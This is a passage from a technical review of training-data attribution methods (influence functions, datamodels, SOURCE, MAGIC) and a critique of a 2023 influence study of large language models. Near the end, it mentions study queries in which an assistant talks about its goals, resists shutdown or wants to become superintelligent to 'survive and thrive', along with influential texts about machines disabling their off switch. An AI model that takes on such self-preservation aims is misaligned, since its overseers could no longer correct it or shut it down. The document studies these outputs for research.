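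Datamodels get both of these cases right. In random halves of a large dataset, each passage makes a difference about half the time, so it receives a weight of 0.5, and the two weights add up to 1. An influence function instead measures the effect of each example while all the others are present. This difference helps explain why a linear datamodel can be accurate where a sum of influence estimates is not. Park and colleagues train TRAK's networks on random subsets partly to handle duplicates.

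Datamodels also fail when there are five copies of the passage. A copy makes a difference only when the other four are missing, which happens in about 1 in 16 random halves of the training set, so the five weights add up to 5/16 instead of 1. This error would barely affect the LDS, because all five copies are missing from only about 1 in 32 random halves. A method can therefore have a high LDS and still badly underestimate the effect of removing every copy. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) also warns of drawbacks in additive measures such as the LDS.

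The errors matter most when someone uses the scores to choose a group. The usual shortcut is to take the examples with the highest individual scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that this over-counts near-duplicates. The shortcut can also miss the group with the largest effect. In the regression example with two clusters, it would select the ten copies whose removal has an effect of 22 instead of the ten with an effect of 100.

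*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) took 5,000 training images from MNIST and 5,000 from FashionMNIST, used several methods to choose subsets of different sizes, and trained a new network on each subset. Networks trained on the images with the highest summed influence did worse on held-out data than networks trained on randomly chosen images. On MNIST, the subsets chosen by summed influence left out entire classes because the method kept choosing similar images.

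Correcting each example separately does not solve the problem. Choi and colleagues describe one such method, rescaled influence functions, which adds up the Newton steps for deleting each example on its own. For the ten copies with a leverage of 0.09, it would raise the estimate from 10 to about 11, but the real effect is 100.

Modelling the interactions directly takes a lot of computation because 50,000 examples form about 1.25 billion pairs. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses a compressed representation that can include interactions among many examples without listing every combination. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives an efficient exact search, but only for models in which the effect of removing a group is a ratio of two linear functions of the group's members. Some regression models have this form, but deep networks generally do not.

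### Average effects and particular models

Averaging over seeds makes group effects easier to measure, but it gives the average effect across training runs, not the effect on any one model. Ilyas and colleagues stress that datamodels describe the class of models that a training procedure can produce, not a specific model. If removing a group raises an output by 0.5 under half of the seeds and lowers it by 0.5 under the other half, the average effect is zero, even though removing the group changed the output in every run.

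Someone investigating a deployed chatbot usually cares about one model. An influence estimate uses that model's weights, so it could be right about that model and still poorly predict the average result across retrained models. A low linear datamodeling score (LDS) for estimates from a single model therefore doesn't show whether they are wrong about that model. Averaging the estimates over several models may help partly because they then describe the same average as the retrained models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* uses ten training runs for EK-FAC on a dataset of Wikipedia text, but the developer of a large language model may have only one.

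Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, use a reference specific to one training run. They leave an example out of a single update and then repeat the remaining updates with the same random choices, so they can measure even a small effect without averaging over seeds. This requires a record of the training run, as do attribution methods that use the training path, such as SOURCE and MAGIC, so it can't be done with only the finished weights.

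## Theories that account for the training path and its randomness

An influence function uses only a model's final weights, so it doesn't account for when an example appeared in training or how training would have gone without it. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined five assumptions that might explain why the estimates predict the results of retraining poorly. They found ways around four and concluded that the fifth limits every method based on a first-order approximation.

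### Five assumptions and four repairs

The usual derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, so that each reweighting of the data has exactly one solution. Schioppa and colleagues prove that convexity is unnecessary. If the Hessian at the trained weights has no zero eigenvalue, then for any small reweighting, exactly one nearby setting of the weights gives the new loss the same gradient that the old loss had at the trained weights. The influence formula gives the direction in which that solution moves. The derivation of the proximal Bregman account only needs a loss that is convex in the network's outputs, although Schioppa and colleagues say that the account relies crucially on convexity.

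The second assumption is that the Hessian can be inverted reliably. In their ResNet, the regularization was about 0.0001 while the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, so making the curvature positive would have required damping far larger than the regularization. They instead invert the Hessian only along the directions with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value and hold the weights fixed in all other directions. This stabilises the estimates, but it discards the low-curvature directions that Wang and colleagues later found useful for predicting retraining.

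The third assumption is that the training path doesn't matter. A nearby solution may exist, but nothing guarantees that retraining would reach it. TracIn, an earlier attribution method, is meant to account for the path by adding up dot products of training and test gradients at several points during training. It relies on a fourth assumption, that the contributions of different steps add up, but changing one step changes the weights at which the model computes every later gradient. Schioppa and colleagues derive the term that TracIn leaves out, and including this term fixes both problems in principle.

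The fifth assumption is that the difference between the original run and the reweighted run stays small enough for a linear approximation. They argue that this assumption fails as training continues, even if both runs start from the same weights and use the same batches in the same order.

### How a small difference grows

Gradient descent multiplies a small difference between two runs by about 1 − ηc at each step, where η is the learning rate and c is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the difference. The difference usually shrinks when the curvature is positive, but negative curvature makes it grow, and this growth compounds over successive steps.

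For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and a loss of ¼θ⁴ − ½θ². The loss has equal minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step replaces θ with 1.05θ − 0.05θ³. An early training example has pushed θ to 0.001, and without it θ would have been −0.001. The table compares the actual difference between the two runs with the difference predicted by the derivative along the original run.

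| Further steps | Actual difference | First-order prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.261 | 0.257 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 0.005 |

After 100 steps the prediction is still within 2% of the actual difference, although the difference has grown by a factor of 130. After 200 steps the runs have settled in different minima, even though nothing in this example is random. The derivative describes only tiny movements around the minimum that the original run reached, so it predicts almost no effect.

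Schioppa and colleagues prove a general upper bound on the difference. If S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, the distance between the two sets of weights is at most

CεS(1 + exp(2AS))

where ε is the size of the reweighting, C describes how strongly the reweighting affects the gradient, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient can change. The bound shows how far apart the runs could get, but many runs might stay much closer together.

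### The BERT and ResNet experiments

To find out, they continued training from a saved checkpoint twice, once normally and once with extra weight on 16 training examples. They did this with BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify sentence sentiment, and with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. With both models, the distance between the runs grew exponentially with the accumulated learning rate, quickly at first and then more slowly.

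They then measured how long influence scores remain useful. They computed influence scores at a checkpoint for every pairing of 32 training examples with 16 test examples. For each training example, they continued training with slightly less weight on that example and recorded how each test loss differed from its value in an ordinary run. After every step, they correlated these 512 differences with the influence scores. They repeated the experiment 25 times for BERT and 9 times for ResNet.

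For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For ResNet, it never got much above 0.3 with TracIn scores, but it faded more slowly. The scores' predictive power also faded for T5, another language model, and for a vision transformer. Hessian-based scores had no predictive power when the researchers used conjugate gradients, which assume positive curvature, but had some when they used a related method that doesn't.

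The fading was probably faster in this experiment than it would be for an ordinary deletion. The researchers subtracted one hundredth of the example's loss at every step, whereas deleting one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images reduces the average loss by one fifty-thousandth of that image's loss. Their change was 500 times as large. When divergence grows exponentially, a smaller change only delays it, but the delay could last for much of a training run.

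They also computed the scores only once, at the starting checkpoint. The scores could become inaccurate because the gradients and curvature changed during training, even while the effect of the example was still linear. The experiment does not separate this cause from a loss of linearity, so it is weaker evidence against methods that differentiate through the whole path.

### Correcting predictions with a few training steps

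Schioppa and colleagues still endorse influence functions for predicting the effect of brief fine-tuning, and used them to correct individual mistakes. For each misclassified test example, they either took the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction and relabeled them with the test example's correct class, or took the 50 that most opposed the prediction and kept their labels. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples for at most 50 steps.

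Both approaches corrected BERT's mistakes much more often than relabelling random examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction did. For ResNet, relabelling the supporting examples raised the success rate by only 2% on average and reduced the number of steps by 6%. Training on the opposing examples did not work well, because only 54% of them had the correct label.

The researchers also tested 14 misclassified online comments, each paired with an influential training comment that they judged to be mislabelled. Correcting the paired training comment fixed the model's prediction in 3.0 steps on average, compared with 5.1 steps when they shuffled the pairs. This is a practical use of influence functions, but it doesn't show that the training comment caused the original mistake, because fine-tuning on any sufficiently similar comment might have fixed it.

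### Unrolled differentiation

Unrolled differentiation computes how the final weights depend on an example by following its effect through the training steps. It doesn't require training to have reached a minimum.

Suppose θ starts at 0, the loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)², and the learning rate is 0.5. Each step then moves θ halfway towards the current number. Training the model on 10 and then 2 moves θ from 0 to 5 and then to 3.5.

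If the number 10 has a weight of 1 + ε, the first step takes θ to 5 + 5ε. The second step moves it halfway to 2, which gives 3.5 + 2.5ε. The second step halves the effect of the first because it multiplies any earlier change by 1 − 0.5 × 1. Setting ε to −1 removes the number 10 and gives a predicted final value of 1, which is exactly what skipping the first step would give.

Training order matters. The table shows how the final θ changes when the first or second step leaves out the number 10. The influence estimate uses the average curvature and the final weight, without damping.

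| Order | Final θ | Actual change | Unrolled | TracIn's sum | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 2 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −5.0 | −3.25 |
| 2, then 10 | 5.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −2.25 |

TracIn's sum is too large when the number 10 comes first because it ignores how the second step changes the first step's effect. The influence estimate ranks the two orders backwards. It is larger when 10 comes first because the final θ is then farther from 10, which makes the gradient larger.

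For a network trained by stochastic gradient descent with batches of B examples, the first-order effect of leaving z out of step k is

(η/B)(I − ηH_last) … (I − ηH_next) ∇L(z, θₖ)

H_next is the Hessian for the step after k, and H_last is the one for the final step. If training uses z in several steps, their effects add up, each with its own product of factors from the steps that follow it. The formula is exact in the two-step example because each update is linear in θ, but it is only a linear approximation in a deep network.

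The calculation takes a lot of computing resources because it needs the weights at every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reported in 2024 that no one had done it exactly on a model with more than about 300,000 parameters. Some researchers had used fewer resources by unrolling only the last epoch, but this leaves out everything the model learned earlier.

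### SOURCE

The same paper introduces SOURCE, a cheaper approximation that works from a handful of checkpoints. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and assumes that the average gradients and Hessians stay constant within each one. It can then replace the long product of steps with a formula. In a direction with curvature σ, an example seen throughout a segment has an effect proportional to

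(1 − exp(−sσ)) / σ

where s is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps in the segment. Each later segment multiplies this effect by exp(−sσ), using its own values of s and σ.

Suppose s is 10 in every segment. In a direction with curvature 1, the first expression is almost exactly 1, which matches the undamped influence function. The next segment nearly erases this effect, multiplying it by about 0.00005. In a direction with curvature 0.01, the expression is about 9.5, while the undamped influence function would give 100, because the segment is too short for the parameters to move that far. However, about 90% of the effect remains after the next segment. Early examples therefore leave most of their lasting effect in the flatter directions.

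In most experiments, the researchers used six checkpoints and three segments. With these settings, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions computed with EK-FAC, or three times as much if it averages the weights within each segment. It also requires the learning rates and other details of training, which people outside the developer's organisation often don't have.

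The table shows the LDS for a small network trained on FashionMNIST, where the researchers measured the effects of training on random halves of the data. The last column combines scores from ten models.

| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE with averaged weights | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

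With ten models, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every standard task except CIFAR-10. Its advantage was clearer when the researchers stopped training after three epochs, or trained on one dataset and then another and estimated the influence of the first. SOURCE also did better on linear and logistic regressions that had not converged, and its lead shrank as training continued. Those regressions are convex, so the gain there cannot come from handling multiple minima.

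Part of SOURCE's advantage over influence functions may come from damping. The researchers used a damping of only 0.00000001 for influence functions, whereas SOURCE's formula limits the effect of flat directions much as substantial damping would. Comparing SOURCE with influence functions that use well-tuned damping would better show how much the information about the training path itself contributes.

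### MAGIC

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the exact derivative through the whole training run, without SOURCE's approximations. They call this derivative the influence function, although that name usually refers to the inverse-Hessian formula, which is different.

MAGIC fixes the starting weights, the order of the data and every other source of randomness. It starts with the gradient of the query's loss at the final weights and works backwards through training. At each step, it calculates how much each example in the batch affected the query's loss through that update, then carries the gradient back to the weights before the update. One backward pass gives scores for every training example. For T training steps, MAGIC holds about log T checkpoints in memory and recomputes the other weights, which takes about T log T additional steps.

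MAGIC requires three to five times as much computation per query as training the model. One query on CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes on one processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC needs another backward pass for every new query, whereas the computation for the other methods stays roughly constant. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) builds on MAGIC with a method meant to recover the scores for many queries together.

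Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets containing 1% of the training data and retrained with the same seed. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while existing methods scored about 0.25. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to follow instructions. On this model, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the actual size of the changes in loss. Its accuracy declined when they removed as much as 20% of the data, as expected of a linear approximation.

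These scores cover a narrower case than most LDS results, because MAGIC predicts what would have happened to one particular model and the test therefore excludes the noise from different seeds. ASTRA's LDS of 0.6 came from a different experimental design, so the gap between 0.6 and 0.96 does not measure the difference in quality between the methods. Still, MAGIC's results show that a first-order method can predict retraining over a full run. So the limit that Schioppa and colleagues describe is not universal, and how soon it applies depends on how training is set up.

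MAGIC requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights of the examples, but many standard training procedures do not respond this way. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. This often makes the rest of training smooth enough, but MAGIC then gives no scores for the data in those first steps.

### Long training runs and the choice of optimizer

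*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a model with 86 million parameters, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, 0.4% growth compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, far above the largest value a standard 32-bit number can hold. As a result, 45% of the scores were not finite.

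Limiting the size of the gradient during the backward pass produced finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. This evidence is limited because the researchers retrained on only 12 subsets per seed, so even a moderate true correlation could have produced these results. Limiting the gradient also stops MAGIC from computing the exact derivative.

Scores for short stretches of training were much more accurate. In a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues started at four checkpoints and computed scores for the next 100 steps. The median LDS was at least 0.99 at three checkpoints and at least 0.86 at the other. A dot product of gradients had an LDS near zero on the same retraining runs. In the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 for a 400-step stretch, but the researchers also changed the batch size, so they could not attribute the fall to length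 alone.

Deng and colleagues studied the sources of such errors more systematically and found that the largest avoidable error came from using formulas for plain gradient descent on models trained with AdamW. AdamW, the standard optimizer for large models, scales each weight's update according to that weight's past gradients, so removing an example affects later updates in ways that the plain formula omits. They derived a formula for AdamW and compared estimates from both formulas with actual runs that left an example out of one update. The table gives the Spearman correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they tested.

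| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | Plain formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
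| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Even with the right optimizer, the estimates were poor at high learning rates. Most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining after the omitted update, the two quantities that determine S in the bound Schioppa and colleagues derived. Near the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on the MNIST networks.

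Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. On the MNIST networks, the estimates had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. The method could help users decide which scores to trust, although the researchers have not tested it on language models.

### Attribution noise across seeds

An influence score can be accurate for one training run but a poor guide to another. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Results for whole categories of data were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples, for instance, were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When the researchers removed all the worked examples from a continued training run, the model solved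 none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of random data.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, therefore treated the effect of a training example as a random variable and compared its average with its variation across training runs. Such variation also made the ImageNet retraining results hard to interpret, but these datasets were small enough to test every pair of training and test images. One had 150 training images from three classes of MNIST, and the other had 500 from CIFAR-10. They trained networks with ten seeds, with and without each training image, and used the last five checkpoints of each run.

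For each pair of training and test images, Nguyen and colleagues calculated a p-value for the hypothesis that removing the training image has no average effect on the test image. The average p-value on MNIST was 0.025 when only the order of the data varied, but 0.331 when the starting weights varied. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.487 and 0.692. Influence estimates had a similar pattern, with average p-values of 0.352 on MNIST and 0.575 on CIFAR-10 when the starting weights varied. The researchers concluded that noise usually obscures the effect of a single example. They found few pairs with a consistent effect and recommend using attribution only for those pairs.

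Their test gives only a rough measure of how often an effect exists. If every effect were zero, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so their 0.692 is suspiciously high. A likely reason is that they calculated the average effect from runs with matching seeds but the variance from all pairs of runs, including those with different seeds. Suppose a test image's loss is 1.0 under one seed and 2.0 under another, and removing a training image adds 0.01 in both cases. The effect is consistent, but the variance would mostly reflect the difference of 1.0 between the seeds. The p-values are useful for comparing sources of noise, but they probably understate how many effects a comparison with matching seeds throughout could detect.

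Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds would also answer the question about the average model. This would require a separate calculation for each seed.

### Influence on a distribution of models

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues argue that the spread of training outcomes is itself worth predicting. Each training run draws one model from a distribution, and removing an example from the training data shifts that distribution. They define the example's distributional influence as the difference between the distributions of some measurement, such as a test loss, with and without the example.

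Under this definition, one can measure the difference by comparing means or variances, or by using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution's values would have to move to match the other's. These measures can give different results, because removing an example may hardly change the average output but make the outputs much more variable.

In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one example changed the average prediction most, while removing a different example changed the distribution of predictions most. Removing the second example made the predictions much more uncertain but shifted their average only modestly. They also used unrolled differentiation to find MNIST images that strongly affected the variance of a prediction but not its mean, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

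To make these predictions, they train several models on the full dataset and use unrolled differentiation to estimate how each would change without the example. They then compare the original and adjusted outputs. This takes far fewer runs than retraining for every example, but an error in the linear approximation will still affect the estimated distribution.

### When influence functions emerge as a limit

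Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation after sufficiently long training, even when the loss is not convex. They treat the weights and their derivatives as a random process that each new batch updates. When the batches are drawn independently at random, this process is a Markov chain, whose next state depends only on its current state and the new batch, so they can study the distribution it approaches over time.

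A simplified case shows where the inverse Hessian comes from. Consider one direction with constant curvature c, and let r be the estimated change in the weight from removing z. If g is the gradient of z's loss and n is the number of training examples, then on average each step replaces r with

(1 − ηc)r + ηg/n

If c is positive and the learning rate is small enough, r approaches g/(nc), which is exactly the undamped influence estimate for removing z. This simplified argument assumes that the model spends a long time in a region where the curvature is positive and the gradients and curvature are roughly stable, but it allows for other minima elsewhere.

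The number of steps it takes r to approach its limit depends on the curvature c. With a learning rate of 0.01, r reaches more than 99.99% of its limit after 1,000 steps if c is 1, but only about 1% if c is 0.001. In flat directions, an undamped influence function can therefore greatly overstate an example's effect on a model trained for a limited time. Damping reduces this error because, like SOURCE's formula, it limits the effect of flat directions.

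The distributional argument is closer than the PBRF to the question most users want to answer, because it starts with the effect of changing the data during training. It also keeps the original training process, while the PBRF replaces the training objective. But it requires long training, whereas the PBRF applies no matter how early training stopped. The distributional argument is therefore a weak basis for using influence functions on a large language model whose gradients and curvature are still changing when training ends. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* warns that both may change drastically during the pretraining of large transformers.

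Neither justification guarantees that the linear approximation holds when someone actually removes an example. In the case with two minima, the derivative was fairly accurate for 100 steps and then missed the main effect completely.

### Bayesian influence functions

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also obtain influence functions by assuming that the trained weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, which gives higher probability to weights with lower loss. If the probability of θ is proportional to exp(−mJ(θ)), where J is the average training loss and m controls how tightly the distribution concentrates on low losses, then giving more weight to z changes the average loss on a test example t at a rate of

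−m × covariance of L(t, θ) and L(z, θ)

The covariance is positive if the two losses tend to rise and fall together across the distribution. More weight on z then shifts the distribution toward models that do well on both examples. If J is quadratic and the two losses are linear in the weights, the expression equals the classical influence formula, because the covariance matrix of the weights is H⁻¹/m.

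Kreer and colleagues (2026) use this relationship in their Bayesian influence functions. They sample many settings of the weights near the trained model and calculate the covariance between the losses, which avoids inverting a Hessian. The method can also detect effects that the classical formula misses. In the network whose output is uvx, the classical influence is zero when both weights are zero, but sampling varies the two weights together. The losses of two examples that both need a larger output then rise and fall together as uv varies, so the estimated influence is nonzero.

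Kreer and colleagues report state-of-the-art results in predicting the outcomes of retraining experiments. Their method avoids the error from approximating the Hessian but introduces sampling error. With 1,000 independent samples, the random error in a correlation near zero is about 0.03, which may be larger than the true correlation for most training examples. Because the samples stay near one trained model, they usually don't include the distant minima that training might have reached with different data.

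## The 2023 influence study of large language models

Most of the experiments described so far measured how well influence scores predict the effect of changing the data. Grosse and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and the AI company Anthropic, instead used the scores to study how large language models generalise from their training text.

The study was observational, and the researchers never removed a passage and retrained a model. They computed scores for finished models, read the highest-scoring passages and drew conclusions about what the models had learned. Each finding therefore combines a measurement with an interpretation. The measurements are estimates of the PBRF, and the researchers did not test whether the PBRF captures the learning they cared about. According to *Under the Influence*, earlier empirical work on the pretraining of language models had assumed that influence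 functions work as intended.

### Models, queries and searches

The four models had 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied with influence functions had about 300 million. Each query consisted of a prompt and a completion. A training sequence's score estimates how much one more copy of it would raise the log-probability of the whole completion. A score of 0.1 means that the completion would become about 10.5% more likely, and a score of 1 means that it would become 2.7 times as likely.

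Grosse and colleagues chose the queries themselves. The 29 queries in their appendix include simple facts, famous quotations, arithmetic problems, code, translations and conversations in which an AI assistant talks about its goals. A hand-picked set can show that a pattern exists, but not how common it is among a model's outputs.

Many of the completions came from an assistant that was larger than all four models and had also been through fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The scores therefore describe how pretraining text affects the chance that a smaller, untuned model would produce the assistant's words. The researchers thought this could help explain how the model became able to produce a response before fine-tuning, but not why the assistant gave that response rather than another. They were also unsure how far their conclusions apply to the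 larger model, because the patterns changed so much with size.

Scoring every training sequence would have taken as much computation as pretraining, so the study used two kinds of partial search. One kept only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most words with the query, giving more weight to rare words. In a talk about the project, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) said this filter added too much bias because it missed passages related to the query by theme rather than wording. The other search scanned unfiltered 512-token sequences and scored about 50 queries at once to share the computation among them.

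To decide how much unfiltered text to scan, Grosse and colleagues estimated how many sequences they would need to find ten that scored as high as the top ten from the word-overlap search. The estimate was about 5 million for most queries, and they scanned at least 10 million, or about 5 billion tokens. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports that Anthropic trained earlier models of up to 52 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, while *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 850 billion for Anthropic models of up to that size. If the models in the influence study used similar amounts, the scan covered roughly 1% of their training text. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed sequences more influential than the ones they found.

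### How concentrated influence is

A few sequences had much higher scores than the rest. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The researchers call this a crude measure because it leaves out negative scores. If many of the small scores are noise around zero, counting only the positive ones inflates the total and makes influence look less concentrated than it is.

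Even the highest scores were small in absolute terms. For eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. A 60-token reply in which each token had a probability of one third would have a log-probability of about −66, so a training sequence that raised it by 1 would have only a small effect. Grosse and colleagues inferred that the models had learned these outputs from many sequences together.

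That inference is reasonable for the text they scanned, but harder to extend to the whole corpus. They fitted a power law to the 500 highest scores among 5 million sequences. In a power law, the number of sequences above a given score falls by a constant factor each time the score doubles, so very high scores are rare but not negligible. For the shutdown query, the fitted exponent was 2.28. Under the formula they give, a corpus 100 times as large as the scan would typically have a top score about 7.5 times as high. They also state that the fitted distribution has an infinite standard deviation, which is true only under another convention for the exponent, and under that convention the top score would typically be about 36 times as high. Under either convention, the lack of scores above 1 in the scan doesn't show that the rest of the corpus has none.

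The study's statistical test rejected the power law for two of the eight queries, and the result for a third was borderline.

### More abstract matches in larger models

In the smallest model, the top sequences tended to share short strings of words with the query, while in the largest they tended to share its theme. The researchers describe this as one of their most consistent trends. The table shows the sequences they displayed for seven queries, with scores.

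| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant rejects a trade between helpfulness and harmlessness | Commentary on parody that includes "race to the bottom" (0.681) | Article on designing goals for AI agents (0.126) |
| How to measure inflation | Economics text that names the Consumer Price Index (0.122) | Economics text that names the Consumer Price Index (0.055) |
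| An arithmetic problem about selling clips | Court case about clips in a lift (0.411) | Worked sums about numbers of friends (0.081) |
| Binary search code with the names disguised | The letters A, B and C repeated (0.149) | Binary search written in Java (0.015) |
| A joke account of Canada's prime minister | Post about remixing a Nickelback song (2.570) | Satire about Brexit (0.096) |
| A plan to make paperclips | The word "paper" repeated (0.910) | Essay on self-aware machines (0.075) |
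| An assistant states its goals | Instructions for hacking a game server (0.229) | Article on machines that resist being switched off (0.088) |

The examples that show this striking contrast were selected. The researchers displayed the large model's third-ranked sequence for the binary search query because it was an interesting case, and the fourth-ranked sequence for the paperclip query. They also mostly left out sequences that got almost all of their influence from a handful of tokens, which they marked as spurious because such sequences often looked irrelevant.

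Grosse and colleagues filter sequences by taking the square root of the sum of the squared token scores and dividing it by the sum of their absolute values. They exclude a sequence as spurious if the result is above 2/3. If all the influence comes from one token, the result is 1. With two equally influential tokens it is 0.71, still above the limit, and with three it is 0.58. They say they do not know whether the excluded sequences reflect errors in the calculation or real influence. They adopted the rule because these sequences looked irrelevant, so it isn't surprising that the remaining ones look more relevant. The displayed examples are therefore weak evidence of how often the unfiltered ranking finds related text.

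The appendices list several top sequences for some queries. They include ten in full for the shutdown query on the largest model. Four involve talking machines, including a science-fiction scene with the computer Hal and a script of chatbot replies. Two are about survival, one with a man dying of thirst in a desert and the other with aliens deciding whether humans may live. One is an argument that nobody can take part of a person's body without consent. The other three, about a one-dimensional world, a US intelligence report on jihadists and a fraudulent truck purchase, have no obvious connection to the query.

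Some of these ten sequences also share wording with the query. The alien story contains "continue existing", which the researchers treated as a superficial match in the smallest model. The intelligence report contains "the continuation of", and the passage on bodily consent contains "do not consent". The list is still clearly more thematic than the smallest model's, in which all of the top 20 sequences shared short phrases with the query and were at most vaguely related to it in meaning.

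#### What the crowdworkers saw

The researchers also hired crowdworkers to describe how top sequences related to seven of the queries. The workers saw six sequences per query from each of three models, 126 pairs in all, including sequences the filter had marked. Grosse and colleagues report that the workers found most of them relevant.

This procedure made it easy for workers to find connections. The instructions said that the excerpts may have influenced the chatbot, asked workers to explain how, and warned that some connections might be subtle. Workers could answer that a text was irrelevant, but they saw no randomly chosen texts, so it is unknown how often they would have found a connection by chance. One worker linked a passage about photography to a question about a bullet because both involve "shots". Another suggested that computer code might relate to a wage calculation because it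 contained dollar signs.

The workers' descriptions support the trend for some queries. For an arithmetic problem about babysitting pay, most of the largest model's top six sequences contained arithmetic or word problems. The smallest model's top six were one sequence about German politics and five of computer code, and the workers saw no connection between five of the six and the problem.

The pattern reversed for a simple factual query about the first US president. Four of the smallest model's top six sequences mentioned George Washington, but only two of the largest model's did, and its highest-scoring sequence was about the television series *Doctor Who*. The largest model's scores were all between 0.010 and 0.014. It may already have given the correct answer such a high probability that no training sequence could raise it much, which would make the ranking more prone to error.

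The study's tables also raise doubts about the size of the scores. In the smallest model, the passage on German politics had a score of 9.924 for the babysitting problem. Taken literally, this score means that one more copy of the passage in the training data would make the correct worked solution about 20,000 times as likely. Linearization error or a poor curvature estimate is a much more plausible explanation. A ranking can be correct even when the scores are wrong in scale, but here the implausible score was also at the top of the ranking.

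It is also unclear how stable the lists are. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that EK-FAC gave poor results for one of the 2023 queries on a different model with 2.8 billion parameters, and that repeated runs sometimes disagreed. That search covered only 400 passages, however.

#### Influence across languages

The translation test compares model sizes in a more controlled way. For each model, Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for two English queries, the shutdown conversation and a sentence about what water is made of. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the same English sequences against the translations. In the smallest model, the sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries. The influence rose with model size, and Grosse said that in the largest model it was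 as strong across languages as within English.

The researchers picked the sequences for their high scores in English, which could only have made the Korean and Turkish scores look weaker by comparison. The selection therefore can't explain the strong Korean and Turkish results in the largest model, and shared wording can't explain much of them, since the languages have few words in common. Two queries and twenty sequences per model are too few to establish that larger models generalise better between languages, but these results support the idea that abstraction grows with model size more firmly than the displayed examples do.

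### What different layers contribute

EK-FAC treats layers as independent, so a sequence's score is the sum of the contributions from each layer. For the largest model, Grosse and colleagues averaged these contributions over the top 500 sequences for each of 50 queries and found that influence was spread almost evenly from the lower layers to the upper ones.

Influence was spread less evenly across the layers for individual queries. For famous quotations and simple facts, it came mostly from the upper layers, which are closest to the output. For arithmetic, code and translation, it came mostly from the middle layers. Influence on role-play queries also came mostly from the middle layers, with some from the lower and upper ones. The smallest model's patterns were roughly similar but less consistent, and its results for arithmetic and code had no clear pattern.

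The researchers then re-ranked the 10,000 sequences that scored highest for the whole network, using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. When the assistant's reply was about becoming superintelligent in order to "survive and thrive", the upper layers gave high scores to a business text with that phrase, the lower layers to a passage on fake video that contained the word "superintelligent", and the middle layers to an article about why a machine with a goal might disable its own off switch. For the inflation query, the top sequence from the middle layers discussed several economic indicators without naming the Consumer Price Index, while the top sequences from the other layers named it.

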